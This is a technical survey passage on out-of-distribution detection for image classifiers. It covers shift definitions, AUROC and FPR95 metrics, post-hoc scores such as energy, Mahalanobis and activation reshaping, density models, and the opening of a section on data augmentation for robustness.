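# Out-of-distribution detection and its relation to robustness and data augmentation

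## Unfamiliar inputs and the two ways to respond to them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine learning model is in use, that an input comes from a different source than the model's training data. This mismatch between training data and later inputs is called distribution shift. Research on robustness also addresses distribution shift, but aims to keep the model's answers correct despite it. Most work on both concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

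A network trained on clear photographs of cats and dogs may receive different kinds of unfamiliar input. If the input is an out-of-focus photograph of a dog, a good classifier would still label it "dog". If it is a photograph of an aeroplane, neither label is right, and the best the system can do is flag the picture and pass it to a person. An ordinary classifier can only choose between "cat" and "dog". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even label the aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

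### What changes in each kind of shift

A joint distribution, p(x, y), gives the probability of meeting an input x together with a label y. It splits into two factors, and there are two ways to make the split:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes which images appear and how often, p(y | x) is the chance that a given image has a given label, and p(y) is how common each class is. Data from the same joint distribution as the training set are in-distribution (ID).

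The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, because the class is familiar but the input looks different. Blurred photographs were rare in training and are now common, so p(x) has changed. The rule linking pictures to labels, p(y | x), is unchanged, because a picture of a dog should be labelled "dog" whether or not it is sharp. The aeroplane is a case of semantic shift, because its class was absent from training. The label "aeroplane" had probability zero and now has a positive probability, so p(y) has changed. Aeroplanes do not look like pets, so p(x) changes too. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes both changes in its definition of semantic shift.

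Other papers define semantic shift differently. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define it as a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays fixed. This definition fits an aeroplane badly, but it separates the two shifts so that an experimenter can try to vary one at a time. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) allow p(x) to change or stay the same. Their example is a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, which shares much of a dog's appearance but belongs to neither class.

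Researchers often mix the two shifts unintentionally in their experiments. In one common test, they train a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and check whether a detector can pick out pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. Wang and colleagues observe that both the classes and the look of the pictures change, so it is unclear which change the detector responded to.

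### Which inputs a system should reject

Robustness here means maintaining classification accuracy under covariate shift. Many papers call this OOD generalization. A robust classifier labels a blurred photo of a dog correctly, whereas a detector built to catch every kind of shift would flag it. The two aims therefore conflict unless someone decides beforehand which changes the system should tolerate.

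Yang and colleagues argue that OOD detection should find inputs to which a model cannot generalise, or to which its designers do not want it to. In most image classification, this means only inputs from new classes, so they call the detection of covariate shift controversial. Medical imaging is one of their exceptions, because a hospital may prefer a classifier that rejects any scan that differs from its training data. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition throughout and counts as OOD any input with an unseen label or with feature values outside the training set. A detection result is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the experimenter used.

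### Why no fixed line separates "in" from "out"

Even with a convention, the boundary is hard to draw. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A standard network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. There is no clear point in this series where the images stop being in-distribution. After the first step, for example, accuracy is 13 points lower, but the network still classifies four in five images correctly.

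Some new classes are easy to recognize, since a dinosaur is plainly not among the ten, but corruption can also make an image's original class unclear. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the most over-exposed dog in their series is still a dog. If no viewer could tell, then p(y | x) has changed too and the shift is no longer purely covariate. They conclude that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that anyone who could state an absolute boundary in advance would already have a perfect detector. In practice, researchers label one dataset ID and another OOD, and measure how well a detector tells them apart.

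Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors under common conditions. Under their definition, a new distribution is OOD if it hardly overlaps with a reference distribution. More precisely, for any share below 100%, say 99%, some region of image-and-label pairs must contain more than that share of the new distribution and practically none of the reference distribution. A picture of a car with the label "car" never occurs in a dataset of animals, so pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier.

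The definition is clean, but what counts as OOD still depends mostly on a convention about what the reference distribution includes. The definition applies to whole distributions, so it cannot classify a single photograph as OOD, and nobody knows the true densities of natural images. If the reference distribution contains only sharp photographs, a collection of blurred dogs is OOD by this definition. Yet Zhang and colleagues treat blurred dogs as in-distribution because their label is on the list.

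Guérin and colleagues would rather drop the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs and judge a monitor by whether it catches the classifier's mistakes. The two standards can disagree because a strict OOD detector rejects an altered image even if the classifier labels it correctly, and is supposed to accept an ordinary test image even if the classifier mislabels it. With new classes, only the second disagreement remains, since a classifier with no aeroplane class cannot label an aeroplane correctly. The objection therefore matters most under covariate shift, which concerns both detection and robustness.

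### From an image to a score

A classifier processes an image in layers. The activations just before the final layer form a vector called the features, often with several hundred numbers or more. The final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which yields positive numbers that add up to one.

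Suppose the blurred dog produces logits of 2 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". Softmax gives "dog" a probability of e⁵ / (e² + e⁵), or about 0.95. Now suppose the aeroplane produces −4 and −1. Both logits are low, but the gap between them is also 3, so softmax again gives "dog" 0.95. The probabilities of the listed classes must add up to one, so none is left for "neither".

A detector reduces what the network computes to a single number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. From here on, a high score means "familiar", so the system accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and flags the rest. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, reverse the sign so that a high score means "unfamiliar", but this makes no substantive difference. A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained classifier without retraining it.

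Statistically, this is a hypothesis test on a single observation, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets out. The null hypothesis is that the image came from the ID distribution, and a score below the threshold rejects it. The alternative is hard to specify because it covers every other distribution the image might have come from, and the designer rarely knows which of them will occur.

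### Measuring a detector

A stricter threshold flags more aeroplanes but also wrongly flags more ordinary dogs. The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

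For example, three pet photographs might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three aeroplane photographs 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. There are nine pairs of one pet and one aeroplane. The pets at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three aeroplanes, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The pet at 0.6 scores higher than the aeroplanes at 0.4 and 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

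FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, instead measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only three pets, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold falls to 0.6. One in three aeroplanes is then accepted, which gives an FPR95 of 0.33 even though the AUROC looks respectable. Not all published figures use this definition. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

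Both measures depend heavily on the choice of OOD data. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs near OOD if they resemble the training data or are hard to detect, and far OOD if they are more distinct or easier to detect. For the pet classifier, a fox is near OOD and an aeroplane is far OOD. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues pair CIFAR-10 with other collections of everyday objects as near OOD, and with digits, textures and scenes as far OOD. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too varied to judge resemblance, they sorted the OOD datasets by how poorly detectors performed on them.

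Inputs that resemble the training data are not always harder to detect, though. Anthony and colleagues tested a skin-lesion classifier on images with ink marks, which its training images lacked. A detector based on distances between features achieved an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which does not. "Near" is therefore best read as a label for a group of test sets rather than a measured distance.

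### Augmentation and invariance

Data augmentation means training on altered copies or mixtures of the training examples, and it is the main practical way to make image classifiers more robust. For example, a developer who expects blurred uploads can blur some of the pet photographs, keep their labels, and train on both versions.

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output or features the same. If blur did not affect the features, the network would classify the blurred dog as it does the sharp one, and a detector that reads only those features could not tell that the image was blurred.

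### Origins

The idea of letting a classifier reject an input is much older than deep learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces its study to papers by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Chow derived an optimal rule for rejecting inputs and showed how rejecting more of them reduces errors. That early work dealt with ambiguity, such as a photograph so dark that it could show either pet. Rejection for novelty, which would cover the aeroplane, has its own literature from the 1980s and 1990s. The difference still matters because a network can give two known classes similar scores on an ordinary input, and can classify an unfamiliar one with high confidence.

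*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda on accidents in machine learning, covers both robustness and detection in its section on distributional change. A model on new data should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that does poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. According to the agenda, the assumption behind covariate shift, an unchanged p(y | x), cannot be tested when the new data have no labels, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

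A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the experimental setup that most later work follows. It took ordinary trained classifiers, used the largest softmax probability as the score, and measured AUROC against other datasets. This probability was a poor measure of confidence, since a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%. It was much better for ranking inputs. Real digits tended to score even higher than the noise, so the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.90, and the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from photographs of scenes was 0.95. The score did badly when the new data resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested against weblogs, the AUROC was only 0.61. The following year, *Enhancing The Reliability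 of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) widened the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, and many competing scores followed.

### What "one system" could mean

Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should handle both shifts, generalising under one and rejecting inputs under the other, and they define the goal as minimising the two risks together. This definition does not show that one classifier can do well on both tasks. It also does not specify what the two tasks would share, for which there are at least three candidates.

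The two responses can share a representation, with the same features used to classify a blurred dog and to flag an aeroplane as unfamiliar. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a separated rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the classifier, from a dependent one, which uses the classifier's own output. Post-hoc detectors are dependent rejectors. They are easy to add, but they can use only the information that training for classification happened to preserve.

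Sharing a training method is a stronger condition than sharing a representation, because a single procedure, such as an augmentation recipe, must improve both accuracy on blurred dogs and detection of aeroplanes. A post-hoc detector shares the classifier's representation but doesn't meet this condition, since the classifier may never have been trained with detection in mind. The integrated rejector described by Hendrickx and colleagues comes closer, because a single model learns to predict and reject together.

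The remaining candidate is a shared test, in which a system earns full credit only if it labels the blurred dog correctly and also flags the aeroplane. Full-spectrum detection tests part of this, because it requires a detector to accept familiar classes under changed conditions while flagging new ones. Wang and colleagues proposed a joint measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, for a different tension, between staying robust to covariate shift and detecting that same shift. Two separate networks, one for each task, could pass a shared test, because it does not restrict how the system works internally.

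## How a detector turns a network's outputs into a score

Post-hoc detectors differ mainly in which part of the network they use. Some compute a score from the logits, some from the features, and some from both. Others edit the features first and then compute a score from the resulting logits. All of them depend on some regularity in how a trained network responds to familiar images, such as large logits or tightly clustered features. These regularities tend to be side effects of training for classification, so a different training recipe can weaken or remove them.

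In the formulas below, fᵢ is the logit for class i and a is the feature vector, whose entries aⱼ are called activations. A high score still means "familiar".

### Scores from the logits

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel was the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, dropped the softmax and used the largest raw logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced a score that combines all the logits:

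maximum softmax probability = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ) / Σₖ exp(fₖ)

maximum logit = maxᵢ fᵢ

energy score = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

The "free energy" of an input, a term from physics, is the negative of the last expression. Familiar inputs therefore have low free energy and a high energy score. The full formula also rescales the logits by a temperature, which detectors usually set to 1.

Three sets of logits show how the scores differ:

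| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0005 |
| (10, 9, 9) | 0.576 | 10 | 10.55 |

Softmax gives the first two inputs the same probability, as with the blurred dog and the aeroplane, because each logit in the second is 5 lower than in the first. The other two scores depend on the overall size of the logits, so they fall by half. If familiar images usually produce a top logit near 10, these scores can flag the input with logits (5, −3, −4), while the softmax score accepts it.

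The logits (10, 9, 9) show how the maximum logit and the energy score differ. The label is uncertain, so the maximum softmax probability is low. The maximum logit is still 10, but the energy score is the highest in the table. In general, the energy score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability, so among inputs with the same maximum logit, it is highest for the one with the least certain label.

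Scoring an input by its maximum logit instead of its maximum softmax probability can help when a classifier has many similar classes. A photograph of a dog that might belong to any of three similar breeds is ambiguous but familiar, and a classifier with 1,000 classes receives many such images. Softmax divides the probability among the breeds, which lowers the maximum probability, but the maximum logit can stay high. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit outperformed earlier methods in all of their large-scale tests, which involved high-resolution images and hundreds of classes.

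All of these scores rely on familiar inputs producing a high, distinct peak in the logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have similar average logits, but unfamiliar ones have a lower maximum and higher logits for the other classes. It proposes scoring an input by the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. That gap is 8.5 for both (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4), so this score also ignores the overall level of the logits.

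There is also an argument that the energy score estimates how common an input is. If exp(fᵢ), divided by a constant Z, is the joint density of the input and class i, then summing over the classes gives

log p(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) − log Z

As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, Z is the same for every input, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. For an ordinary classifier, however, the premise is weak because the standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 100 to every logit of an image would raise the energy score by 100 and leave the loss unchanged. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that cross-entropy training nevertheless helps push down the energy of familiar data, but the loss does not enforce this tendency.

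The size of the logits is in fact an unreliable signal. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability, 53.0% for energy and 49.0% for the maximum logit. GEN, a score from 2023, did better than all three at 43.6%, although it uses only the softmax probabilities. It takes the M largest probabilities p and computes

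GEN score = −Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ

where γ is a small positive exponent. Each term is zero if p is 0 or 1, so the score falls as more classes receive some probability.

Results vary widely between networks, which the averages don't show. With the energy score, one ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, had an FPR95 of 40.1% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection with about 21,000 classes. Without that pretraining, the same architecture had an FPR95 of 90.9%. The softmax score worsened less, from 41.7% to 61.4%.

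### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis score, from 2018, ignores the final layer and asks how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. It requires a preparatory step. The detector passes the training images through the network and computes the average feature vector μᵢ of each class. It then subtracts from each image's features the average for its class and computes a single covariance matrix V for all classes, which records how much the features vary in each direction. The score of a new image is

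Mahalanobis score = −minᵢ (a − μᵢ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − μᵢ)

The matrix V⁻¹ gives less weight to displacement in directions where familiar features vary a lot. Suppose the features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in another. An image 2 units from the "dog" average gets a distance of 2²/4 = 1 if it is displaced in the first direction and 2²/1 = 4 if it is displaced in the second.

This method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein checked both assumptions. In a Gaussian cloud with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors have similar lengths, but in SwinV2-B, an accurate image transformer, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes. The detector scored images with short feature vectors as familiar whether or not they were. This also explains why it can miss completely black or other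 single-colour images, which often produce weak activations. Of 17 kinds of synthetic noise image, the detector failed on 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with another transformer, where failing meant accepting at least 10% of the images as familiar.

To remedy this, Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing anything else. The detector then passed all 17 noise tests on both networks. With SwinV2-B, the FPR95 on NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from classes outside ImageNet, fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Averaged over the 44 classifiers and five datasets, it fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three networks did not benefit. Two of them were transformers trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation, and their feature lengths were already close to what would be expected from a Gaussian. Whether the Mahalanobis score works therefore depends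 partly on how training affects feature lengths, which classification accuracy does not reveal.

The k-th nearest neighbour score, from 2022, does without the Gaussian assumption. The detector stores the normalised features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to the k-th closest:

k-th nearest neighbour score = −‖a/‖a‖ − n₍ₖ₎‖

where n₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. Using the fifth or fiftieth neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The clusters can have any shape, but familiar images must still land close to stored ones. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, this one treats all directions alike, including those in which familiar features hardly vary. In Müller and Hein's comparison its average FPR95 was 48.9%, well behind Mahalanobis++.

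GRAM, from 2020, looks for unusual combinations of activations in many layers. An image network's intermediate layers contain channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at every position in the image. If Fᵢₛ is the activation of channel i at position s, the Gram matrix has the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σₛ Fᵢₛ Fⱼₛ

An entry in a Gram matrix is large if two channels are strongly active in the same places. For each class, the detector first records the smallest and largest value of each entry across the training images. It then measures how far a new image's entries fall outside the range for its predicted class and adds up the deviations across layers. GRAM also uses higher powers of the activations, which give more weight to strong ones. The method assumes that images of a class activate channels together in typical proportions, and it discards the locations of the activations.

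Logit scores and feature scores also differ on images the classifier gets wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified ID images with an AUROC of only 0.68. The nearest-neighbour score had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.84, and GRAM had 0.90 for both. The softmax score reflects both doubt about the label and how unfamiliar the image is. GRAM responds almost entirely to unfamiliarity, so it does no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at finding the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.

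### Combining features and logits

The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so some changes in the features have little effect on any logit. ViM, from 2022, adds this missing information to the energy score. It first finds the main directions in which the features of training images vary. It then splits the features of a new image into the part that lies along those directions and the remainder r:

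ViM score = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ) − α‖r‖

The constant α puts the remainder's length on the same scale as the logits. Suppose two images both have an energy score of 10 and α is 3. If their remainders have lengths 1 and 3, their ViM scores are 10 − 3 × 1 = 7 and 10 − 3 × 3 = 1. ViM stands for virtual-logit matching, because the method treats α‖r‖ as the logit of an extra class, "none of the above". It works if familiar features stay close to a limited set of directions and unfamiliar ones lie farther from them.

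NNGuide, from 2023, multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the training images. For each stored training image it computes the cosine of the angle between that image's features and the new image's, and multiplies this by the training image's own energy score. The average of the k largest products is the guidance term:

NNGuide score = energy score × guidance

An unfamiliar image with large logits can still get a low score if no confidently classified training image has similar features. The method fails if the logits and the feature similarity are both misleading.

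Adding a second signal does not always help. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. For some networks, this hybrid detected pictures of textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on two other OOD datasets. ViM did not consistently beat the single scores either. Both signals come from the same features, so they can share errors.

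### Reshaping the activations

Other methods leave the scoring formula alone, usually the energy score, and change the activations that feed into it. ReAct, from 2021, started from the observation that unfamiliar images often cause a few abnormally strong activations, which inflate the logits. It caps every activation at a limit b, set at a high percentile of the activations on familiar data:

ReAct: aⱼ becomes min(aⱼ, b)

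ASH, from 2023, instead sets most of an image's activations to zero and keeps only the strongest. Its threshold is a percentile of that image's own activations. The simplest version stops there, another replaces the survivors with a single common value, and a third, ASH-S, multiplies them by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above the threshold)

SCALE, from 2024, drops the pruning and multiplies all the activations by exp(r).

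For example, suppose one image has the activations (4, 3, 2, 1) and another has (5, 4, 0.5, 0.5), with a threshold that keeps the top two. Both sets add up to 10. In the first, the top two add up to 7, so r is 10/7 and exp(r) is about 4.2. In the second, they add up to 9, so r is 10/9 and exp(r) is about 3.0. SCALE therefore raises the energy score more for the image whose activation is spread more evenly. The method depends on familiar images having the more even spread.

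In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that these regularities often do not hold. The theory behind SCALE requires the ratio of the activations' mean to their standard deviation to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, but this condition failed in three of the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark. The strong activations that motivated ReAct appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images had weaker top activations than familiar ones, and ReAct performed slightly worse than the plain energy score.

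Scaling has a more serious problem with negative activations. Older networks such as ResNet-50 set negative values to zero before the final layer, so the sum of all activations is at least as large as the sum of the strongest, and r is at least 1. Many newer networks keep negative values. For the activations (3, 2, −2, −2.5), the total is 0.5 and the top two add up to 5, so r is 0.1 and the factor no longer reflects how evenly the activation is spread.

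Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), avoids these assumptions by discarding the sizes of the activations. It sorts the activations of each familiar image, then averages across images at each rank to get a reference profile. For a new image, it replaces the largest activation with the first value in the profile, the second largest with the second value, and so on. With a profile of 4, 3, 2, 1, an image with activations (0.5, 9, 1, 3) becomes (1, 4, 2, 3). The network then computes the logits from these new values, which preserve only the order of the original activations. This made energy scores vary less within both familiar and unfamiliar data, which reduced the overlap between the two. RAS has no setting to tune, whereas ReAct, ASH and SCALE need a threshold that researchers usually choose using some OOD images.

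*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) keeps the scaling but chooses the threshold separately for each image. It slightly changes a small share of the pixels and measures how much the strongest activations shift. They shift more for unfamiliar images, which then receive a smaller scaling factor. The method needs an extra backward pass for each image.

The AUROC values that Guglielmo and Masana report, averaged over the OOD datasets in each setup, show how much these methods depend on the network:

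| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| ReAct | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ASH-S | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| SCALE | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| RAS | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, have negative activations before the final layer. On these networks ASH-S performs far below chance, so it usually ranks unfamiliar images as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

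### Density models

All the scores so far come from a network trained to tell classes apart. A more direct approach is to train a generative model on the familiar images, without labels, to estimate the density p(x), and then flag images with low density. Density seems to be the principled score because it describes how common an image is under the training distribution.

Using a generative model's likelihood as the score often fails in practice. Li and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 and 2019 in which generative models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs from CIFAR-10 itself.

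Part of the explanation is that a point can have high density without being typical. If 1,000 independent numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the joint density is highest where all of them are exactly 0. Yet a random draw of all 1,000 almost always lies about 32 units from that point, because the region around it has so little volume. Similarly, a model trained on natural photographs may assign a high density to a plain grey image even though no such picture occurs in the training set.

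A perfect density model would not solve the problem either, because detection depends on a different quantity. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

p(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / [π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | ID)]

The probability that an input x is OOD depends on how p(x | ID) compares with p(x | OOD). Li and colleagues illustrate this with an input that is a single number. ID values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, OOD values follow one centred on 2, and both have variance 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the ID distribution, 0.054, so a score based on that density alone cannot distinguish them. But if half of all inputs are OOD, the probability that the input is OOD is about 0.2% at −2 and 88% at 2.

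In this example, a worse model is a better detector. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving its centre far to the left makes it fit the data very badly, but the AUROC rises to 0.92 because the model now always ranks the smaller of two numbers as more familiar, which is the right order for this problem.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict with images. They fitted Gaussians, the density model behind the Mahalanobis score, to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a generic one. Each step worsened the fit and improved detection. Among models of different sizes trained on celebrity photographs, those that gave their own data higher likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

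These results complicate Müller and Hein's explanation of why Mahalanobis++ improves detection. Müller and Hein found that normalising the features made them more Gaussian, and they attribute the improvement to this. But normalisation also removes the length of the feature vector from the score, which alone could account for much of the gain.

Another weakness of density is that it depends on how the image is encoded. Storing brightness on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one changes each image's density by a different factor, which can change how the images rank. The ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) stays the same because the factor cancels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* illustrates how a likelihood ratio can separate familiar from unfamiliar data better than density alone. The relative Mahalanobis score, from 2021, applies this idea by comparing the distance to the nearest class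 with the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together. Such a ratio still needs a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution, and that choice limits how well the ratio works.

### Which detectors lead now

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang et al.) compared nearly 40 methods and found that no single one performed best on every dataset. This is still true in 2026, and the best detector now depends mostly on the type of network and how it was trained.

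On ResNet-50, the scaling methods are strongest. AdaSCALE led Guglielmo and Masana's comparison on that network, and SCALE had the best average rank among the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, although its results varied much more with the training recipe than GRAM's. Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with AdaSCALE on eight combinations of network and dataset. A version of AdaSCALE had the highest AUROC in seven, while RAS had the lowest FPR95 in six. A designer who cares about the overall ranking could therefore reasonably choose AdaSCALE, and one who needs a particular threshold could choose RAS.

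Mahalanobis-based methods perform best on larger and newer networks. Mahalanobis++ was the best method for 30 of the 44 classifiers Müller and Hein tested. Computing a Mahalanobis score on features reshaped by RAS can improve on it. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, this combination lowered the FPR95 from 24.3% with Mahalanobis++ to 22.1% on a ConvNeXt-B, and from 72.9% to 50.0% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

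Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) provide the hardest recent test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's validation set for wrongly labelled images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and confirmed 655 of them. These images came through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector has fewer incidental differences to exploit. Six of the eight classifiers did best with a score from the Mahalanobis family. But the best combination of classifier and score still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold, and changing the detector made little difference. On ResNet-50, for example, the best score was only 2.1 percentage points ahead of the next.

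The choice of test images mattered much more. With the most accurate of the eight classifiers and the best detector for each dataset, the FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on the new images. Each of seven detectors performed best on at least one of the 15 datasets. Results from one or two datasets are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on others.

Some new methods improve only slightly on much older ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a curvature-based score that improves the average AUROC on four ImageNet networks by 0.75 percentage points over the strongest baseline, the maximum logit from 2019. Other reported gains are much larger. *Catalyst* (2026), another scaling method, has an average FPR95 of 39.5% on CIFAR-100 when combined with ReAct, compared with 58.4% for AdaSCALE, but this result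 comes from a single type of network. Evidence also suggests that the choice of formula matters less as networks grow. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that simple and complex detectors converge in performance on the features of large pretrained models.

Detectors that work on photographs may not work on other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) applied post-hoc detectors to networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the strongest detector averaged an AUROC of 0.531, barely above chance. Classifiers trained with supervision to detect out-of-distribution inputs reached only 0.543, which suggests that a better scoring formula would not have helped much.

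## How data augmentation makes a classifier robust, and to which shifts

Unlike a post-hoc detector, data augmentation changes the classifier itself, by altering the images it trains on. The gains can be large but are uneven. One method, AugMix, cut a network's error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 11.2%, but it hardly helped a shopfront classifier when the photographs came from another country.

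### How the augmented loss works

Let f(x) be the vector of class probabilities that a network gives for an image x. Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss ℓ(f(x), y) over the training pairs. This loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Augmentation applies a random transformation T to the image and keeps the label:

augmented loss = average of ℓ(f(T(x)), y) over training pairs (x, y) and transformations T

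Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a sharp photograph and 0.60 for a blurred copy. The cross-entropy losses are 0.05 and 0.51. Without augmentation, the network trains only on the sharp photograph, so there is little loss left to reduce. If it trains on both, the average loss is 0.28 and most of it comes from the blurred copy, so training mainly adjusts the weights to recognise the blurred dog. Both copies have the label "dog", so a network that fits both perfectly must be invariant to the blur T, meaning that f(T(x)) = f(x).

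A network that does not fit the augmented data perfectly need not be invariant. If it gave "dog" a probability of 0.755 for both copies, the average loss would again be 0.28, so the augmented loss does not favour consistent answers over inconsistent ones. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the objective as minimising a symmetrised risk (an error averaged over the transformations) rather than finding a symmetric function. Training on augmented data guarantees invariance on the dataset when the loss is convex, but not for deep networks.

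### Altering the image alone or the label as well

Most augmentations alter only the image. The simplest are random crops, left-right flips and colour changes. Random erasing deletes a rectangle, and Cutout is a similar method. AutoAugment searches for the combination of operations, such as rotations and colour changes, that works best on a given task. RandAugment avoids most of that search by picking operations at random from the same list and applying them all at one chosen strength. Style transfer replaces a photograph's textures with those of an artwork.

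Other augmentations alter the label too. Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

mixed image = q x₁ + (1 − q) x₂

mixed label = q y₁ + (1 − q) y₂

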